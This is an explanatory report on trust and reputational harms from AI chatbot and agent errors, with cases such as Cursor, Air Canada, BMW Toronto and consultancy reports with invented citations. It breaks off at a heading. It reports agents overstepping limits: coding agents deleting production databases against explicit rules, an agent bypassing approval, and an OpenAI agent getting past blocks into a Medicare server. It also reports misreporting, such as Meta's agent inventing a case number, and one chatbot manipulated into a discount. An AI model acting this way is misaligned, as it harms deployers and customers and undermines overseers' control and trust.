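# Harms to trust and reputation from AI agent errors: cases, measurement, liability and risk assessment

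## What is a harm to trust or reputation, and how does it differ from a breach?

Companies let AI systems answer customers, draft reports, change files and issue refunds, and those systems make mistakes. Some mistakes cost money at once, but others do most of their damage later, when people who saw or heard of them stop trusting the company or AI systems in general. A trust harm is a fall in people's willingness to rely on a company, a profession or AI systems. A reputational harm is damage to what others believe about a particular person or organisation. Both differ, at least in theory, from the losses caused by a breach, in which someone gets into data or computer systems without permission.

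In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, told customers that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and there had been no break-in. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. The first case looks like a pure harm to trust and the second like a plain breach, although the second is much less clear-cut than it seems.

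### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal a person has set by taking steps of its own, such as answering a customer, issuing a refund or editing files. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, and they treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how much the system does before a person gets involved again. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is near the low end of that scale, and a coding agent that works through a long task and reports at the end is near the high end.

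The scale matters because many of the documented mistakes come from chatbots with little autonomy, which provide only some evidence about agents. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents, and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. Chatbot cases are therefore a reasonable guide to what sort of thing goes wrong, but a worse guide to how far the damage spreads. Some high-autonomy incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, and in some, nobody could undo what the agent had done.

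An agent error is a false statement or wrong action by an AI system that no attacker caused. The best-known kind is hallucination, in which the system presents made-up content as fact, as happened with Cursor's device policy. But an agent can also err without stating anything false. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who run them, describes a hypothetical customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers. Even if every message were true, the company would lose those customers' goodwill.

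The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports, gives the example of a customer service chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model for an insurance company. OpenAI is then the provider, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. One organisation can fill both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A policyholder who gets a wrong answer probably sees only the insurer's name on the page, so the insurer's reputation is at risk first, regardless of whose model made the mistake.

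Security specialists protect three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means data and systems stay correct and free of unauthorised changes. Availability means people can use them when needed. A breach-type harm is a loss from unauthorised access to data or systems, or from their exposure or alteration. A non-security harm is a loss from an AI system's error that did not bypass any protection.

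None of the three properties requires a support bot's answers to be true. A company can keep every customer record confidential, unaltered and online while its bot gives a customer a false answer. Hoffmann applies "integrity" to AI models as well, defining an integrity attack as one that aims to compromise a model's performance. A model that performs badly without being attacked falls under a separate heading, AI failure, which is the most prominent one in the incident database behind the study.

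### Who bears the harm

The easiest harm to see is the one to a customer who relied on the error, meaning that they acted on a statement because they believed it. If a shop's bot tells a customer that a $400 purchase is refundable for 30 days, and the customer buys for that reason but is then refused the refund, the customer is down $400. Another customer who read the same answer but didn't believe it has lost nothing. This kind of harm is therefore hard to count, because the number of false answers can differ from the number of losses.

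The deployer is the next party harmed, because its reputation suffers. It may also have to pay for the refund and for staff to sort out the complaint, but those are ordinary costs that will show up in its accounts. The damage to customers' opinion of it will not show up there, or not for a while.

The third party whom the system spoke about is in a worse position than either. For example, an honest business that a chatbot describes as a scam never agreed to any terms of service and may never see the statement. It may notice only that orders have dropped.

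Finally, the public's general trust can fall, even among people unaffected by any particular mistake. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that global unease about advanced AI had grown after a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A newspaper's one-line judgement is weak evidence, but the incidents it names are security incidents, which suggests that breaches can reduce general trust as well as false answers can.

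The public's share of the harm is hard to attribute to any one event. Hoffmann counts a harm as AI harm only if it is directly linked to what the system did, and excludes harms that build up without separate incidents, so a slow decline in general trust would mostly not count. Victims also may not know whom to distrust. When an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. Chocron and colleagues note that the source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected. A victim who cannot identify the source may well blame AI agents in general.

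For each of these bearers, the direct loss and the later loss of trust are separate quantities. In the refund example, the direct loss is $400, fixed on the day the shop refuses. The later loss is whatever the customer and anyone who hears the story would otherwise have spent there. It could be zero or many times $400. It also depends on what the company does next, because a shop that honours the bot's promise takes on the $400 loss and may keep the customer.

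Some falls in trust are not worth preventing, because a person who stops relying on a bot that makes things up is better off. Hoffmann cites research in which people with lower AI literacy relied more on AI recommendations, while those with higher literacy tended to distrust them too much and made less accurate decisions as a result. Trust harms are clearest when distrust is excessive, or when it falls on someone who did nothing wrong, such as a careful competitor of the company that made the mistake.

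### Three cases on the boundary

So far a breach has an intruder and an agent error does not. Real incidents are less obliging.

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Rental firms could not reach their customer records or bookings, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said three months of reservations were gone. The company recovered its data two days later.

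The agent had been working on a routine task. According to the explanation it generated afterwards, as Crane relayed it, it deleted the database volume to "fix" a credential mismatch, despite a rule that forbade destructive actions without explicit permission. That explanation could be wrong, since a model's account of its own behaviour is also generated text, but the evidence for the deletion and the outage does not depend on it.

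This was a severe loss of availability, much like what a criminal causes by locking a company out of its own files, but it resulted from an agent error and involved no attacker. Similar incidents have occurred elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. They also describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, which had been assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* (September 2026) that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

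The PocketOS case also involves a harm to trust. A driver who arrives at the counter and finds no booking will probably blame the rental firm, even though it did not choose Cursor or Claude and may not have known that PocketOS used them.

The car trade also supplies the opposite case. In December 2023 a user told a California Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, then got it to accept one dollar for a new Tahoe. Other users have got similarly absurd offers from dealers' chatbots. This case involved a playful attacker, but nobody stole or altered any data. The chatbot made a false promise, which might read exactly like one a bot had invented unprompted.

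Published schemes differ in how they classify incidents in which an outsider manipulates an agent. Hoffmann classes prompts that push a model into violating its policies as attacks on AI systems, a form of intentional harm. Chocron and colleagues classify incidents by the intentions of whoever runs the agent, even when outside content has redirected it. The dealer whose agent offered a Tahoe for one dollar meant no harm, so on their definition the harm was unintentional. Both choices make sense for their purposes, because Hoffmann wants to know which safeguard would have helped, while Chocron and colleagues want to know whether the agent's operator will try to hide. The attacker's presence also matters for weighing harms to trust, because an attacker may not rely on what the agent says. The man who asked for the Tahoe did not believe he was getting a bargain. Nobody relied on the offer, so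 the customer lost nothing and the only harm was the dealer's embarrassment.

The Medicare portal case certainly involved unauthorised access. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards typical of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal and found a way to run instructions on the server through its public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

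In security terms, that is a loss of confidentiality and, with the test file, a slight loss of integrity. But nobody had told the agent to break in, and no outsider had hijacked it. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (September 2026), Anthony Albanese described an agent that got around repeated blocks. By the definitions above, the Medicare incident was therefore both an agent error and a breach.

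The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the data were aggregated medical statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) that the information the agent took has since become public. This assessment could change, because OpenAI and the government both had reasons to reassure people and the government has not released its full review, but no evidence so far suggests greater damage.

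The anger was mostly about how OpenAI reported the incident. Its security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email about a day and a half later, and Information Age counts nine days from the email until the prime minister's office heard, a delay that also reflects badly on the government. Albanese objected to both the lateness of OpenAI's notice and the way it was given. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" while describing its direct implications as minor. The government then announced a regulator with powers to penalise AI companies that neglect their security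 obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The last two grounds concern whether the government can believe what companies tell it and rely on them to disclose problems.

Lost trust may not explain the whole reaction. Albanese also said that the implications might be more serious in other areas, which is a concern about future breaches, and "unacceptable" is a politician's judgment rather than a measurement. Even so, the incident exposed few if any records and still helped to produce a national regulator, so the main harm from a breach can be to trust.

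### A working rule

The categories overlap, and a better definition is unlikely to separate them, because "breach" describes what happened to a system and "trust harm" describes what happened to people afterwards. A practical approach is to classify each incident by what went wrong, then list every loss that followed and who bore it.

The first step has a precedent in Wang and colleagues, who deliberately classify the breakdown itself rather than the harm that followed. Keeping the cause separate is useful in practice because the remedy depends on the cause. Hoffmann points out that security practices may reduce misuse and attacks, while performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures. PocketOS needed an agent that could not delete the database on its own initiative, and a better defence against intruders would not have prevented the deletion.

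The second step keeps people from looking only for the losses they expect from a given cause. Under the rule, the Medicare incident is recorded as an agent error that got past a protection, followed by a small loss of confidentiality, a larger loss of trust in OpenAI, and some embarrassment for Services Australia. When a payment only moves a loss from one party to another, the loss counts once. If the shop in the earlier example pays the $400 refund after all, the loss moves from the customer to the shop.

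## What have company chatbots falsely told customers, and what followed?

The best-documented case of a company chatbot misleading a customer is a small claim against Air Canada. The tribunal published the chatbot's words, the customer's payments and its reasoning. Most of the later cases rest on press reports, and one on a single Reddit post.

### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision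 of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

The chatbot's answer was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out requests made after the trip.

Moffatt booked the outbound flight that day for $794.98 and the return on 16 November for $845.38 (Canadian dollars). Moffatt had also phoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused to pay it.

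Moffatt emailed the airline through the winter and sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later, nearly three months after the chatbot gave that answer, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept, and the dispute went to the tribunal.

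Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation", but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one. That claim has five elements, and Rivers found for Moffatt on all of them:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. The ordinary relationship between a company selling a service and a consumer was enough to create one.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it, and its representative had already conceded the point.
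- Air Canada made the statement negligently. A company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Air Canada replied that the right information was elsewhere on the site, but it did not explain why customers should trust that page over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
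- The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, which fitted both the questions beforehand and the persistence afterwards.

Air Canada's weak defence contributed to the finding of negligence. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, points out that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that it had been careful even though the answer was wrong. It gave the tribunal no such account. It also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, without supplying a copy.

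In the best-known part of the decision, Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". He wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's reading of an argument that Air Canada had not explained, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline, as does a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*.

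Rivers calculated the damages using a base fare of $380 each way, plus fixed charges and taxes. On that basis, Moffatt should have paid $979.48 but had paid $1,630.36, a difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the award to $812.02. The decision's own components give damages of $670.88, because two $10 errors each reduced the figure. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, and the discounted outbound flight comes to $464.23 rather than the stated $474.23.

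It isn't clear that this case involved AI. The Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and an update to Sookman's commentary cites a report that the airline had not built it with AI. The conversation took place about three weeks before ChatGPT came out. The case is good evidence of what happens when a customer relies on an automated answer, but it does little to show how often language models invent policies.

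Nobody has reported how many customers Air Canada lost over this, if any. The visible damage is lasting bad publicity over a $650 mistake. Articles about at least five other businesses' chatbots retold the story in 2025 and 2026, though such publicity doesn't necessarily reduce ticket sales.

### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. One user asked why and got an email from "Sam", an AI support bot. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the bot's explanation that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which the bot had invented. A security update seems to have caused the logouts. Michael Truell, co-founder of Cursor's maker Anysphere, wrote that the company had changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether that had ended some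 of them by mistake, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

Sam seems to have written to only a few customers. Far more people relied on the answer after a user posted about it on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, where readers took it as official confirmation. Programmers often work on several machines, so a one-device limit was a serious matter to them. Several said on Reddit that they were cancelling because of the made-up rule, the news site dev.ua reported.

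No customer reported losing money, but some cancelled their subscriptions because of a rule that did not exist. Anysphere corrected the error on Reddit about three hours later, saying users could run Cursor on as many machines as they liked. Truell also apologised there.

The number of users who cancelled is unknown, and accounts vary. eWeek wrote that some users "threatened" to cancel, while Goldman wrote of "a wave of cancellations" in one paragraph and "reports of users cancelling" in another. *Incident 1039*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, says the incident "reportedly led to subscription cancellations". The entry lists Goldman's article as one of its three reports, so it isn't independent confirmation.

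It is also hard to tell which grievance made people leave. The logouts annoyed users, who were also angry that Sam had passed for a person. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, blamed the company for not telling customers that Sam was a bot. Melanie Warrick, a customer whom Goldman interviewed, had stopped using Cursor over a different problem, a persistent error to which support sent the same canned reply several times. A monthly total of lost subscribers would not distinguish her from the others.

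Whatever the number, the company kept growing. When the story broke, Anysphere had reached $100 million in annual revenue and was reportedly discussing a valuation of nearly $10 billion. By December, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) described it as a $29 billion startup whose AI handled 80% of its employees' support tickets. But a valuation reflects what investors expect, and a company growing that fast could lose many customers without outsiders noticing.

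### Prices that were too good, or too bad

In June 2026, BMW Toronto faced a complaint about a chatbot that had offered a customer too much for his car. Zack Giacomelli had bought a 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership, and after it developed expensive problems, he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. The chatbot, "Quinn from BMW Toronto", texted him an offer of $27,162.79 (Canadian), exactly the balance of his car loan. He asked for more, $28,500 according to Jalopnik or $28,000 according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Quinn replied that this sounded reasonable and proposed that he come in at 3:30 that day to "lock in".

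Giacomelli had little time to rely on any of it. According to a CBC report quoted by The Autopian, a sales consultant phoned "moments later" to withdraw the offer and explained that Quinn was an AI chatbot. The dealership's real offer was about $20,000.

He was about $7,000 worse off than he had believed a few minutes earlier, but he still had the car, and no report mentions another buyer he had turned away. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless counts financial and emotional harm to him. The dealership reinstated the $27,162.79 offer after CBC contacted it. *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), an editorial in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, puts that at about $7,000 more than the car was worth, so the dealer bore the cost of the mistake. No court had to decide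 whether contract law on mistaken offers would have forced it to pay.

BMW Toronto corrected the price faster than Cursor corrected the false statement about its policy, but the correction upset the customer, Giacomelli, who wanted the dealer to honour the wrong price. A deployer that measures only how quickly it fixes false statements would count this case as a success.

The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the dealership's offer, and that Quinn was meant only to relay offers made by people. If so, the chatbot mislabeled a real number rather than inventing one. The dealership has since reserved such offers for human staff and is making changes so that customers know when they are dealing with AI.

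The evidence of damaged trust is mainly Giacomelli's own anger and the headlines. Canadian Auto Dealer's editor worried that other dealers would hear the story and put off using AI, but the showroom gossip he described was imagined. He was also arguing that dealers should keep adopting the technology.

A month later, the subscription toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer about a price rise. It meant to say that 48 rolls would go from $66 to $69.50, but a typo made that $69.50 for 24 rolls. This implied a jump from $1.38 to $2.90 a roll, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, when the true increase was about 5%. When the customer queried it, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price and apologised for "unclear messaging".

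The customer was suspicious enough to write to the company, and then received what appeared to be its confirmation. No report mentions anyone paying the wrong price or cancelling. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, the company told reporters that it shut the agent down "immediately" and sent a corrected email, but the accounts don't say how long passed between the false answer and the fix. CXM asserts that the incident did no lasting damage, but it was writing only a week after the controversy, which is early to judge.

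As at BMW Toronto, the agent here passed on somebody else's mistake. Outdated information is a third cause of wrong prices. According to a University of Sydney article (2026) on Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, a language model has no access to current prices unless the company connects it to a live database, and a weak connection can produce outdated ones. So only some of these errors are hallucinations in the strict sense. A better model might not have invented Cursor's policy, but it still could not quote the right price if it had been given only a wrong one.

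### New York City's business chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. Reporters at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that following its advice would lead businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) gives examples. According to the chatbot's answers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

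These answers came from reporters' tests, and it is unclear whether any business acted on them. If one did, it could have harmed people who never used the chatbot, such as a waiter whose employer kept part of the tips.

Correction took far longer than in any of the company cases. The city kept the bot online, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that April, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, even though the bot was meant to answer business owners' questions about city regulations. Mayor Eric Adams promised "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take, but didn't take it down until early February 2026, about 22 months later.

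By then a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of his predecessor's waste. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city spent that money on a poor product, but did not lose it because of any particular false answer. Mamdani also had an incentive to blame someone else for a $12 billion budget gap. His remarks show that a bad chatbot can become a political liability, but not whether business owners now trust the city's advice less.

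### Agents that act, or seem to

In all these cases, the system only produced text. An agent that can also change prices or issue refunds could cause a loss without anyone first believing what it said, but well-documented cases involving customers are scarce.

In February 2026 the owner of a small British online shop described a case on Reddit. The shop's chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., and the owner was happy with it for more than six months. Then a customer spent an hour talking to it. By the owner's account, as dev.ua reported it, the customer got the bot to demonstrate its arithmetic, then to calculate percentage discounts on a hypothetical order, and pretended to be impressed. The bot produced a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

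The customer placed an order for more than £8,000. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that when the shop's system rejected the discount code, the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order comments. The deposit suggests that the customer relied on the offer, though they had coaxed the chatbot for an hour and so probably knew the shop had not meant to offer 80% off. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue. If £8,000 was the full price, the discount would have cost the shop £6,400. Neither account names the shop, so its reputation was probably not badly damaged.

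The agent produced something that looked like a discount code, and the owner avoided a loss because the checkout did not recognise it. If the owner had given the agent access to the real discount system, it could have created a working code in the same conversation.

In April 2026, Meta's support agent on Facebook reported an action it had not taken. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos about the outdoors, needed to change the name on his page before he could earn money from it. Mitchell recounts that Bennett sent dozens of messages over several days, and that the agent assured him it was passing his request to a person and gave him a case number. When Bennett challenged it, the agent replied that it had made the number up, though his question had suggested that answer. The exchange did not get him the name change. He lost days of effort and perhaps some income, but nobody has estimated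 the loss.

The AI system Claudius certainly did act, since it ran a shop's stock and pricing by itself. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025) attributes a financial loss to Claudius's poor decisions. The business bore that loss directly, whether or not a customer believed anything false.

### The cases side by side

| Case | False statement | Who relied on it | Direct loss | Time to correction | Visible damage to trust |
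|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Bereavement refund available after travel | One passenger | C$650.88 in damages, C$812.02 in all | Nearly 3 months to an admission, 15 to an award | Years of retelling; no count of lost customers |
| Cursor, 2025 | One device per subscription | A few customers, then forum readers | None reported by customers | About 3 hours | Announced cancellations, no count |
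| BMW Toronto, 2026 | Buy-back at C$27,162.79 | One customer, briefly | About C$7,000, borne by the dealer | Moments to withdraw; unknown to reinstate | Angry customer, national coverage |
| Who Gives A Crap, 2026 | Price per roll to double | One customer | None reported | Unknown; agent shut down once the company knew | Press coverage |
| New York City, 2023–26 | Illegal business practices allowed | Unknown | Unknown | About 22 months from the April 2024 report to removal | Mayor's public criticism |
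| British online shop, 2026 | 80% discount code | One customer, doubtfully | None after refund of the deposit | Unknown | Threat to sue |
| Meta, 2026 | Request passed to a person | One page owner | Days of effort; income unknown | Never, except when challenged | Press coverage |

The known direct losses are small. The loss column has some figures because customers kept receipts and screenshots, and because a tribunal and a dealer had to settle on an amount. The last column has no figures. Anysphere could presumably compare its cancellations in that week of April 2025 with those in an ordinary week, but no published report includes such a comparison.

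Cursor's lost revenue from cancellations could easily exceed Moffatt's damages. One per cent of its $100 million annual revenue would be $1 million a year, more than a thousand times what Moffatt was awarded. Nobody outside the company knows what share Cursor actually lost, and even a full count of cancellations would mix people who left over the false rule with people who were tired of being logged out. Unlike news reports, experiments can separate those causes by giving a false answer to some people and not to others.

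The cases also do not show that a quick correction protects trust. Cursor corrected its error within hours, yet it is the only company in the table with reported cancellations. Air Canada took months and has none on record. The most likely reason is that the customers differed. Cursor's were programmers who read the same forums and could cancel a subscription immediately, whereas Moffatt was one Air Canada passenger who had already paid for two tickets.

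## What happened when invented citations reached clients and courts?

Unlike a customer who asks a chatbot about refunds, a client who commissions a report or a judge who reads a brief expects a professional to have checked the text first. Invented references have repeatedly got past that check. One consultancy lost part of a government fee because of them, and courts have dealt with AI-generated falsehoods in more than 2,300 cases. The tools were mostly chatbots and research assistants with little autonomy, and a person usually put their name to the result, so these cases are better evidence about human checking than about agents acting alone.

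### Why a false reference looks right

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. References follow a rigid pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers. A model can fill in that pattern for an article that does not exist, because predicting the next word does not involve looking anything up.

A PwC report on electric car charging networks, for example, cited a 2024 article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh. The reference listed three authors, a real journal, a volume, an issue, page numbers and a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication online. Investigators found no trace of the article, according to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series on consultancies' publications. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and false references.

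A model connected to a search engine can find a real page and still get the details wrong when it writes the reference. A KPMG report cited an article called "Transforming Operations via Agentic AI", and the closest match that GPTZero found was "ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI". Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, warned in a post quoted in Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) that a model can also fabricate citations when asked to fix a document's formatting code. So a false reference doesn't prove that the author never read a real source.

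A named source probably also makes readers less likely to check. It tells them where to look, but also suggests that somebody already has. Looking up one reference may take a few minutes, and a reader with 50 of them will probably try two or three, or none. The closest evidence comes from Fortune (2026), which reported that papers with invented citations had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. This does not show that the citations made reviewers less careful, since reviewers may never look up references in any paper.

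### The reports that clients paid for

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government A$440,000 for a report on penalties in the welfare system. In 2025, Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in it. They included academic works that never existed and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to *When AI «hallucinates»*, an article from the Madrid engineering school ETSII UPM. Rudge complained that the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read, and that the false quotation misstated the law to the government.

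Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and returned the final payment. It then republished the report without the fictitious citations and added a note about Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. This partial refund is the only repayment reported in these consultancy cases.

A similar incident followed at Deloitte Canada a month later, according to the accountancy magazine AB. The Canadian outlet The Independent reported it that November, according to the business magazine Raconteur. Deloitte acknowledged the errors in both countries and submitted amended reports.

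The Australian case is the best established of the consultancy cases, because the firm conceded the errors and gave money back. It is also the clearest example of the risk that a client will rely on such errors. A government that reads a false quotation from a judge may act on the wrong view of the law, although there is no report that the Australian government did.

### The reports that firms published themselves

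The later cases mostly concern reports that firms published to advertise their expertise. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes PwC's reports as designed to attract consulting work in the Middle East. Readers paid nothing for them, so there was no fee to return. The harm falls on the firm's reputation, on readers who use the claims and on the organisations the reports describe.

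GPTZero found the errors in all of the reports below, and it has a commercial interest in finding them. Its software flags any citation it cannot verify online, which produces false alarms. Its staff then check the flagged citations by hand.

| Report | References | What GPTZero found | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY Canada, on fraud in loyalty schemes (2025) | 27 | 16 to nonexistent sources, 4 more that may not exist online | Recalled the report in May 2026 |
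| KPMG, on AI agents and customers (October 2025) | 45 | 5 accurate, 28 altered versions of real sources, 12 untraceable | Removed the report in June 2026 |
| PwC Middle East, four reports (2024–2026) | No total given | 4 fake references, and claims that their sources did not support | Said in July 2026 that it was updating some citations |
| Accenture and IE University, on AI in African farming (2025) | 89 | 15 flagged | Blamed human error in November 2026 and promised a corrected version |

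The counts in the third column cover different kinds of error. EY's 16 references led to sources that did not exist. Most of KPMG's sources were real but cited with the wrong titles or authors, and GPTZero classed 16 of the 28 altered references as hallucinations. A headline that calls all of these "fake citations" makes the two reports sound alike.

More seriously, many of the sources in the KPMG report did not support the claims attached to them. GPTZero compared 33 identifiable sources with the text and judged that 12 supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not support it. The report cited an article about the telecoms company KPN as an example of the use of AI agents, but the agents in the article were human. Another source, a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway, did not mention AI.

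Even an accurate reference did not guarantee that the source supported the claim. KPMG's citation about the bank UBS had the right title, but the article did not describe an AI agent. Its citation about Nike had the wrong title and author, but the article supported the claim. Anyone who checked only whether the cited sources exist would accept the UBS claim and reject the Nike one.

The best evidence against KPMG's report came from four organisations it described. UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that the report was wrong about their use of AI, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). It is less clear how the errors arose. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents and copied the results without checking them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident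 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

PwC's reports contained few false references, and the unsupported claims around them matter more. One report promoted a PwC framework called "Citizen Pulse" and stated that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it, but none of the cited sources supported this. GPTZero concluded that PwC appeared to have invented both the product and the four government customers. That may go too far, because PwC Australia ran surveys under that name between 2018 and 2023. Another report put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million. The source gave 3.58 million, and 13 million matches a separate figure for electric cars sold there.

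*PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors* (Umesh, 2026) relays the Financial Times' finding that the PwC reports contained fabricated citations, misattributed material and unverifiable information. One web address in the reports contained a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT, which is strong evidence of AI use for that reference but not for the others. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that PwC Middle East told the Financial Times it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". That statement does not address the claim about four governments.

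Accenture told the Financial Times that its review of the farming paper had found human error and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but it declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. Whatever the cause, the paper did contain mistakes. For example, it credited AI with detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, but GPTZero pointed out that the cited study was about African cocoa. The headline total of 31 flagged citations includes 16 from two research papers that Accenture staff posted online and that were not official company publications. Tech Times UK notes that Accenture's known response does not cover those two papers.

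Accenture's explanation is possible. Toby Murray, who had seen the problem while reviewing for a computer security conference, complained in May that people were treating minor bibliographic errors as potential hallucinations, when ordinary citation generators such as Google Scholar also make mistakes. GPTZero points to the pattern of the errors. In KPMG's list, 40 of 45 references had wrong titles, and a person copying titles from real pages would rarely paraphrase nearly all of them. That argument is strong for KPMG but weaker for Accenture, where GPTZero flagged 15 of 89 references.

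None of these firms has reported losing a client over the errors, but the false claims have persisted elsewhere. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report, and GPTZero got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to repeat claims from it. People who read those claims there may never learn that KPMG removed the report.

### From Mata v. Avianca to a database of 2,334 cases

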